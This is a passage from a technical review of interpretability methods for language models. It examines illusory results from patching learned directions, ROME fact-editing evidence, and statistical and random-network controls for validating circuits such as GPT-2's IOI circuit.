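A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a vector $v$ of length 1. Patching along it changes the activation $h$ just enough to give it the other run's value along $v$:

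$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

A run with $x = 1$ gives $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and a run with $x = 5$ gives $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching the working neuron's value from the second run into the first gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching the disconnected neuron doesn't change the output because its outgoing weight is zero, and patching the dormant neuron doesn't change it because its value is 0 in both runs.

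Suppose we now patch along the sum of the disconnected and dormant neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the working neuron had received the new value, although it still holds 1. The patch picks up the difference between the runs from the disconnected neuron and changes the output through the dormant neuron. No input to this network could give the dormant neuron a value of 2.

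### The illusion in the IOI task

Researchers often use training to find the direction in a model's activations that carries a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model answer as if the variable had changed. The training rewards only the answer, so a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway can score as well as one the model actually uses.

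Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained such directions for the order of the two names in IOI prompts. They patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names swapped. In GPT-2 small, MLP layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal where the repeated name first appeared, and the name movers, which use that signal. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed at the last word. At 100%, the right and wrong names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

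| Patch | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The whole-layer patch gives every neuron the value it would have had on the other prompt, so the layer's normal response to name order cannot explain the effect of patching the learned direction.

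Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction supports the same conclusion. The layer turns 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The disconnected part lies in those dimensions, and removing it eliminated most of the intervention's effect. Prompts with different name orders were also much further apart along the disconnected part than along the rest, as one would expect if the rest is dormant.

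Overfitting to particular prompts does not explain the result, because the test used new names, objects and places and a new sentence template. An experiment with random weights gives the best evidence that the direction reveals little about the layer. The researchers built an MLP layer with random weights of matching scale, trained a direction in its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction did. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so the effect requires only that a layer receive the name order from the residual stream and that its output reach the name movers.

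The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The S-inhibition heads write to it, which supports the role that the IOI paper gave them. But the check for a disconnected part was less independent here, because it assumed that the IOI circuit is right about the name movers. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers counted as disconnected whatever doesn't affect where the three name movers attend.

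Makelov, Lange and Nanda expect dormant routes in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed a recalled fact, but only when the disconnected part was included. They connect this to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact by changing one MLP layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, a change along a single direction closely matched ROME's edit. Without its disconnected part, that change achieved less than 0.1% of the possible gain in the new fact's probability. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

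### The case against calling it an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed DAS, rejects the word "illusion". The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger also co-authored the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

They argue mainly that a direction the network really uses can fail the check for a disconnected part. They take the working neuron, $(0, 0, 1)$, and remove the part that has no effect on the output, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the change remains.

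That figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5, so the working neuron keeps its full effect. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.) The check still fails in this network because the illusory direction also keeps its full effect. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and every direction with any effect reduces to that one after its disconnected part is removed.

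The check does work if we treat the disconnected and dormant neurons as one component and leave the working neuron outside it. Patching that whole component gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1. Removing the disconnected neuron from the illusory direction leaves only the dormant neuron, and patching that doesn't change the output either. GPT-2 resembles this arrangement, with MLP layer 8 as the component and the residual stream carrying the signal around it.

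The diagnosis therefore depends on where the boundaries between components lie, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda acknowledge. They show that rotating the three-neuron network's coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would mix an MLP layer's values with those of other components that do different work. This defence is reasonable for claims about components, such as circuit claims.

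Wu and colleagues also argue that disconnected parts are normal. A network's activations vary along a surface determined by its inputs (in the example, the line through $(1, 0, 1)$), and that surface can extend into dimensions that later layers ignore. They are right about this, so a disconnected part alone doesn't show that a direction is illusory. Patching a whole layer keeps the activations on this surface, but patching part of a layer can move them off it. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that interchange interventions, their term for activation patching, stay on the surface by construction. In the example, the illusory patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$, which is off the line. Patching the working neuron gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which is also off the line, so leaving the surface doesn't show that a direction is illusory either.

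Critics also object that the learned MLP direction hardly works. It changed the model's answer on 4.2% of prompts, whereas their own DAS experiments on another task reached about 85%, so they interpret the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. This comparison is too harsh, because patching the entire residual stream changed the answer on only 54.8% of prompts, and a single component can contribute without changing the answer by itself. The learned directions did change the model's answers on factual recall.

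The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would see well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". For example, the MLP layer might contain two directions that both carry name order and normally cancel out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda accept this possibility, and GPT-2 small does have heads that work against each other. But the random layer could not have learned such a pair, and it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components contained one. Either way, a claim that localises name order to the layer as a whole is wrong, because a pair that cancels passes nothing on in ordinary runs.

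### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues classify divergences as harmless or pernicious by their consequences, and the same divergence can be harmless to one claim but pernicious to another. A divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it, for example because the next weight matrix maps the added vector to zero. It may also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. A divergence can be pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural activations, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher didn't test.

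They illustrate a hidden pathway with a network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The third unit receives $a + b - c - d$, where $(a, b, c, d)$ is the activation of the previous layer. The two natural class A activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the two for class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. None of them activates the third unit.

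To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. For the first class B activation, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now receives $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the network outputs A. This output came through a unit that plays no part in recognising natural members of class A, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the average difference encodes the class.

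Grant and colleagues check this by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. The network stops answering A, and they conclude that the divergence had caused the switch. This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because an average of natural activations can be unnatural itself, and the network does not assign this point to class A even though it is the average of the two class A activations.

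They extend the example with a value that represents the context. At context values below 0.75, the patched network answers A, as intended. Above 0.75, it gives a third answer, which no natural activation produces at context values below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the third answer.

To reduce divergence, they add a penalty to the training of learned directions. Let $\hat{h}$ be the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ the average of natural activations from inputs whose variables already have the intended values. The counterfactual latent loss is

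$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}).$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations (how far one set of points has to move to match the other) from 0.032 to 0.007, and both kinds of training had success rates above 99%. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that had not appeared in training, and differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in success on those classes.

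The transfer result is good evidence that reducing divergence helps in this simple setting. It doesn't show that the penalty removes hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues say the penalty cannot guarantee this. The penalty's target is also an average, and their example shows that averages can be unnatural.

### How the training objective inflates an effect

Intervening on a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from training the direction. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it copies everything the network computed at that location and involves no training.

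Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the output responds roughly linearly, then

$$\text{whole-state effect} = w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{effect along } d = (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta),$$

where $d$ has length 1. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole-state effect. One direction can therefore exceed the whole exactly when the others together push the output back.

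The largest possible effect belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$ (below 90°), this effect exceeds the whole-state effect by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output depends equally on both, $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which the input never changes, and the perpendicular patch moves it back. The negative effect comes from this reversal, not from a mechanism that opposes the behaviour.

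If the output depends only on the second coordinate, $w = (0, 1)$, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The two coordinates are again the disconnected and dormant pair. In the three-neuron network, the angle is about 72°, so patching along some direction moves the output 2.08 times as far as patching all three neurons. Patching along the illusory direction moves the output exactly as far as patching all three neurons, so comparing the two effects would not flag it.

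When a single learned direction $d$ is used for many pairs of prompts, its average effect is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top)$ over the pairs. The eigenvalues of $M$ sum to the whole-state effect, and the direction's average effect lies between the smallest and largest of them. The network and the prompts determine this range, and the training objective determines where the effect falls within it.

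Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. With this loss, patching along the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. They then changed only the loss, so that it penalised any deviation from the whole-state effect. Training from the same starting points now produced effects that differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%.

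This is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at that point in the network. In tasks with two possible answers, the angle formula also predicted the largest achievable effect before training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. One exception is an IOI task with twenty names, where no single direction exceeded the whole-state effect in any model.

Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared in the six smallest models. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these effects were small (the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt). Much of DAS's larger effect came from attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend to a word they otherwise would not. Freezing the attention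 patterns removed 58% of the difference between the methods but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

The linear theory is less accurate inside the network. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The objective still influenced the learned effects, which stayed close to the whole-state effect of the particular place when the loss targeted that effect.

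These results complicate the success case in the Makelov paper. The direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole residual stream removed only 123.6%, so part of the direction's measured effect is excess. The direction may still be the right one, because the comparison concerns only the size of its effect, and the evidence from the S-inhibition heads and the name movers' attention still stands. The results also affect method rankings. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on CausalGym, a benchmark that compares ways of locating variables in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this gap to DAS's objective, not to better localisation.

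### Checks for whole components and for learned directions

The IOI circuit consists of whole heads, and nobody trained a direction inside them. Several of the checks therefore don't apply to it.

| Check | Learned direction | Circuit of whole components |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the disconnected part | Applies | Does not apply |
| Compare spreads along the two parts | Applies | Does not apply |
| Compare with patching the whole component | Applies | Does not apply |
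| Change the training objective | Applies | Applies only if the test uses trained values |
| Look for activity that never occurs on natural prompts | Applies | Applies |
| Test in other contexts | Applies | Applies |
| Freeze attention | Applies | Applies, but may remove a real mechanism |

Trained replacement values, such as the constants in optimal ablation, again raise the question of how the training objective affects the result, this time for whole components. Results from freezing attention in the IOI circuit need careful interpretation. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so the proposed mechanism predicts a loss of effect when attention is frozen.

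Whole-component tests can still put a network in an unnatural state. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole state at two words of a movie review, the adjective and the verb, with the corresponding state from a review with the opposite sentiment. In two of the layers, this moved the output about 1.2 times as far as replacing the entire review did. Every inserted vector came from an unmodified run of the model, and the intervention involved no training, so the excess must come from mixing states from two different prompts.

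The test behind the IOI circuit's 87% score mixes far more activations, because it replaces the output of every head outside the circuit at once. Researchers can check this test by comparing the name movers' attention in that run with their attention on ordinary prompts. If the name movers attend to different tokens and the logit difference stays high, the score reflects some other route to the answer.

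## Does the circuit do better than a suitable control?

The IOI circuit's score of 87% doesn't show how well a different set of 26 heads would have scored in the same test. If most such sets scored 80%, there would be little reason to single these heads out. A large drop in performance after ablation has a similar weakness as evidence, because removing enough of a network damages it regardless of which parts are removed.

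Researchers interpret either number by comparing it with the result for a negative control, a case that lacks the claimed mechanism. They also need positive controls, models with known circuits, to check that their tests accept true circuits and reject false ones.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random circuits of the same size | Any subgraph this large would do as well |
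| Random edges of the same type in the same layers | The circuit's size and depth explain its effect |
| The same ablation on an unrelated task | The components serve many tasks, and removing them harms the model in general |
| The same analysis on an untrained network | The architecture or the input text produces the finding without any learning |
| A model with a known circuit | The test can't tell true circuits from false ones |

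### Three tests of an ideal circuit

Shi and colleagues built comparisons of this kind into five hypothesis tests and ran them on six circuits. Two circuits come from Tracr models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a short sequence. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The last two circuits come from much smaller transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated phrases, and the docstring circuit completes variable names in Python documentation.

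Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, and the test rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject the hypothesis.

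The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score on a prompt. If $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their scores, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1,$$

which means that the circuit wins on 40% to 60% of prompts. The IOI circuit won on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. All four failed.

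Passing the test would not have proved equivalence. If a circuit won on 5 of 20 prompts, about the same rate as the IOI circuit, the p-value would be 13%, and the circuit would pass because 20 prompts are too few to detect the difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this test and the independence test miss a real difference.

The equivalence criterion also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Even a perfect circuit would fail if the criterion were taken literally, because a circuit that always ties with the model never scores higher. Both Tracr circuits tie in this way, and the paper counts them as passing without applying the test.

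The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. To test this, Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then repeatedly shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts and counted how often shuffling produced a stronger dependence.

Induction was the only circuit from a trained model to pass, with a p-value of 0.67. The p-value was 0.01 for IOI and docstring, and 0.000 to three decimals for greater-than. Induction's pass is also weak evidence. The measured dependence rounds to 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstring, so their different results may partly reflect how much data each test had.

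The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Removing almost any edge changes the scores a little, so the test needs a standard for what counts as negligible. To set that standard, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the average change in score. They collected 10,000 such changes for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 for each of the others.

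The null hypothesis is that removing the tested edge has a larger effect than removing an added edge in more than 90% of comparisons. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested. The test assumes that the added paths are useless. If some of them supply a part of the mechanism that the circuit lacks, the standard is too high and useful edges can fail.

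| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sequence reversal (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |

A pass here means that the null hypothesis is not rejected. The caption of the paper's results table gives the ticks the opposite meaning, but only this reading fits the text and the p-values. The paper also contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. The main text describes it as minimal, but an appendix reports that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

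Some circuits are far from minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges without changing its faithfulness, compared with about 20% for IOI. Such a circuit may still contain the mechanism, but an edge's inclusion in the circuit is poor evidence that it takes part.

### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit can fail all three ideal tests and still be far better than chance. Shi and colleagues used two more flexible tests to compare the candidate with random circuits. They built each random circuit by taking random walks through the graph from input to output and adding the resulting paths until the circuit had the required number of edges. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the candidate is unremarkable, so the candidate passes if the data contradict that hypothesis.

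The sufficiency test compares how closely the candidate and the random circuits reproduce the full model's scores. The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the probability of at least 96 wins would be

$$\sum_{k=96}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{100-k} \approx 2.4\%.$$

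The probability of at least 95 wins would be 5.8%, just above the 5% limit, so the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90% the size of the full model. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% the size of the full model. These results make luck an unlikely explanation, but the IOI result is weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests, because a very large random circuit can fail by lacking just a few essential edges. If a behaviour needs 100 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge independently with 90% probability, it contains all 100 only about 0.003% of the time ($0.9^{100}$). The candidate circuit may therefore outperform it easily despite having faults of its own.

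Shi and colleagues also estimate how often a random circuit contains the whole candidate circuit. If the candidate is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the candidate. The two rates followed broadly similar curves as the random circuits grew. They were closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two circuits had performed similarly in the sufficiency test.

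The partial necessity test removes circuits instead of keeping them. Its null hypothesis is that, at most 90% of the time, removing the candidate does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn only from edges outside the candidate. The docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model and so could include some of the candidate's own edges.

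Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger, up to the full model. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

Knocking out only the circuit can cause a larger drop in performance than knocking out the whole model because of how the ablation works. Replacing every activation with its value from a corrupted prompt just produces the model's output on that prompt. For IOI, that prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the output should show little preference between the names. Knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which can move the output further from the original than having no preference would, for instance if the model now favours the wrong name. A larger drop therefore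 doesn't always mean that the ablation removed more of the mechanism, and Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout effects alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

### Edges matched by type and layer

A random path can also differ from a circuit in the layers it passes through and the types of component it connects. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, controlled for this in a study of whether models expect a person or an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". The researchers measured the difference between the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people and the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

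They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters by a gradient-based estimate of each edge's effect, then restored clean values along the highest-ranked edges in a corrupted run. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size, matched by edge type and layer where possible, had a faithfulness of about zero, 86 to 94 percentage points lower than the highest-ranked sets.

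The comparison also makes it less likely that the result comes from clean signal leaking along edges outside the circuit, because signal could leak around the random sets too, and they still failed. But any algorithm that selects edges by their estimated effect can easily outperform matched random edges.

Punzo and colleagues therefore also compared the 20 highest-ranked edges with other highly ranked ones. Ablating the top 20 lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the model. They also ablated other sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, some with consecutive ranks and 100 chosen at random. The most damaging of these sets still left faithfulness at 0.58.

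This is good evidence that the top 20 edges matter much more than other important edges, but it doesn't show that they are specific to animacy. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which contributes little directly to the choice between people and things. Many later components may depend on that layer for information about the words in the prompt. If so, cutting the edge would also harm performance on other tasks.

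### Ablation on unrelated tasks

*Criterion V4 — Alternative Exclusion*, a web page from a project on the validity of circuit claims, uses the term "hub alternative" for the possibility that a component is a general-purpose hub with no special role in the claimed computation. The page recommends checking task specificity. A researcher can do this by ablating the same components while the model performs an unrelated task.

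A circuit ablation needs a random control on both the circuit's own task and a comparison task, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Suppose removing a circuit lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on indirect object identification (IOI) and by 10 on a factual recall task, while removing matched random heads lowers accuracy by 10 on both. The extra 50 points on IOI are then specific to that task. If removing the circuit lowered accuracy by 60 points on both tasks, its heads would be important, but their effect on IOI could be part of a general failure.

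The replacement values also have to suit each task. Inserting activations from an IOI prompt into a geography question would add irrelevant names, so the resulting damage would be weak evidence of what the components normally do. Values from each task's own corrupted prompts avoid this problem, but the test would then miss a hub that supplies the same information on the original and corrupted prompts. Averages over ordinary text would be more likely to detect such a hub.

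A component can fail this control and still belong to the circuit. For example, the IOI circuit contains induction heads, which could plausibly continue repeated phrases in other tasks and still carry out a step of IOI. Failing would refute only the stronger claim that the components serve only that task. Punzo and colleagues tested their circuits on new sentences and new sets of possible answers, but every test concerned animacy, so none could reveal a hub.

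### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the full analysis on a neural network that can't contain the mechanism, to see whether the analysis still finds it. The check is similar to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

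The researcher randomises the network's weights $B$ times and repeats the analysis on each version. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score, such as the faithfulness of the circuit found in it, and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks as controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With 100, it is about 1%. The search for a circuit has to be repeated on each random network. Otherwise the comparison favors the trained network, because only its circuit was chosen by a search.

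The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers, so a comparison with guessing would have credited the trained layers with information that came from the input.

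What a randomised control tests depends on how much of the model is randomised. In an experiment on the locations of places, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept Pythia-160m's trained embeddings and randomised only the later weights. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The figure fell to about 38% after the randomised layers, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones. This comparison isolates what the later layers had learned. Shuffling the answers or using a partly trained version of the model would test other things.

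An untrained GPT-2 small can't perform IOI, so its average logit difference should be close to zero, and measuring a circuit's faithfulness as a percentage of that difference would mean dividing by a number near zero. A researcher could instead search randomly initialized networks for small circuits that reproduce each network's own outputs. If the search usually succeeded, finding a small, faithful circuit in the trained model would be weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

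Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders, whose features some researchers use as circuit components. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then had to use the description to recognise which tokens activated the feature.

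In the largest model, the descriptions of features from trained and randomised networks scored about equally well. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained network random vectors in place of its word embeddings, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that consistent word embeddings are enough to produce easily described features. The randomised versions of the smallest model scored lower, so the similarity doesn't hold at every size.

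The features still differed in a way that the description scores didn't capture. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in the randomised networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing the network learned. But their result means that when a circuit is made of autoencoder features, a readable description of a feature is poor evidence that it performs a computation learned in training. The result doesn't weaken evidence from ablation.

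### Models with known circuits

Negative controls show whether a method finds circuits where there are none. To test whether it recognises a real circuit, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know, such as a Tracr model. Both Tracr circuits passed Shi and colleagues' ideal tests, so the tests can accept a correct circuit, at least in an easy case. To show that the tests also reject incorrect circuits, researchers would have to introduce deliberate errors, for example by replacing some of the known edges with others. Even in a compiled model, which circuit counts as correct depends on the ablation method, as the dispute over X-Proportion showed.

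Tracr models also differ greatly from ordinary ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in Tracr models are zero and that the models have no superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A search algorithm tuned on such models might rely on those zeros. InterpBench instead uses gradient descent to train 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

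The training assigns each step of the known program to a component of the network and combines three penalties:

1. Replace the value of one program step with its value on another input, and do the same to the matching component of the network. Penalise the network if the two outputs differ.
2. Replace the activation of a component that has no assigned step. Penalise the network if its output departs from the correct answer.
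3. Run the network without any intervention and penalise wrong answers.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacks the second penalty. Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained this way, the components assigned to a step behaved as intended, but some unassigned components also had large effects on the output. Pairs of networks trained with and without the penalty would be useful for checking tests of completeness, because both nominally follow the same circuit, but the one trained without the penalty has relevant components outside it.

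Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based models to compare search algorithms. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that selects whole nodes ($p \approx 0.0004$). The difference was much less clear in an earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from a gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts came close to ACDC. This result gave Punzo and colleagues, who later used that version for their animacy circuits, some independent reason to trust its rankings.

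Some evidence suggests that these results apply beyond the benchmark. For 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench models, Tracr models and ordinary transformers trained on the same task. They measured each model's accuracy after ablating the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The ordinary transformers' accuracy correlated more closely with that of the InterpBench models than with that of the Tracr models. But each ordinary transformer was also trained on a single artificial task, so the comparison doesn't extend to models trained on general text.

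InterpBench leaves out several difficulties that GPT-2 presents. Each of its models performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition. The second penalty discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, and so works against the backups and scattered contributions that complicate the IOI circuit. Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, which zero ablation would detect but resampling would not. The benchmark's IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, and each step of its simplified circuit occupies a whole layer. That circuit is much easier to find than the original one in GPT-2 small.

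Failure on these models is therefore more informative than success. If a method misses a known circuit in a small, single-task network, there is little reason to trust its results on GPT-2. Finding the circuit is a minimum requirement, and a method that meets it may still fail where a model has redundant components or uses the same ones for many tasks.

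## Can backup components hide part of the mechanism?

Ablating a component can leave the output almost unchanged even if the model normally relies on that component, because other components may make up for the loss. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the IOI circuit (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had made up most of the difference. Backup name movers, which normally add little to the right name's logit, now raised it, and the two negative name movers lowered it less. A researcher who judged the name movers by this ablation alone would have left them out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues had found them with path patching, which prevents later heads from responding to the change.

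### AND, OR and additive gates

Whether patching detects a component depends on how its output combines with other components' outputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy transformer in which two heads, A and B, feed one neuron, which receives the sum $x$ of their outputs. An AND gate outputs $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and an OR gate outputs $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each head sends 1 to these gates, or 0 if ablated. An additive gate outputs $x$, and B sends it 1.5 instead of 1.

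| Gate | Both active | Only A active | Only B active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising one head moves a gate from the "both active" column to one of the middle two, and denoising one head moves it there from the "neither active" column. Noising therefore reveals both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. The additive gate's output changes in every case.

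Search algorithms can do slightly better than single patches. ACDC, for example, makes each removal permanent before it tests the next edge. Once it has removed one input of an OR gate, the other becomes essential and ACDC keeps it, so the search order determines which input ends up in the circuit. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect with all the other edges intact, so it finds neither input in the toy model.

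### Patching in both directions

Chen and colleagues propose running a search once with noising and once with denoising. They classify edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as additive. This takes at most twice as much computation as the original search.

They tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small and then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. The table shows how much the component still affected the output, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

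| Type of edge | Both kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
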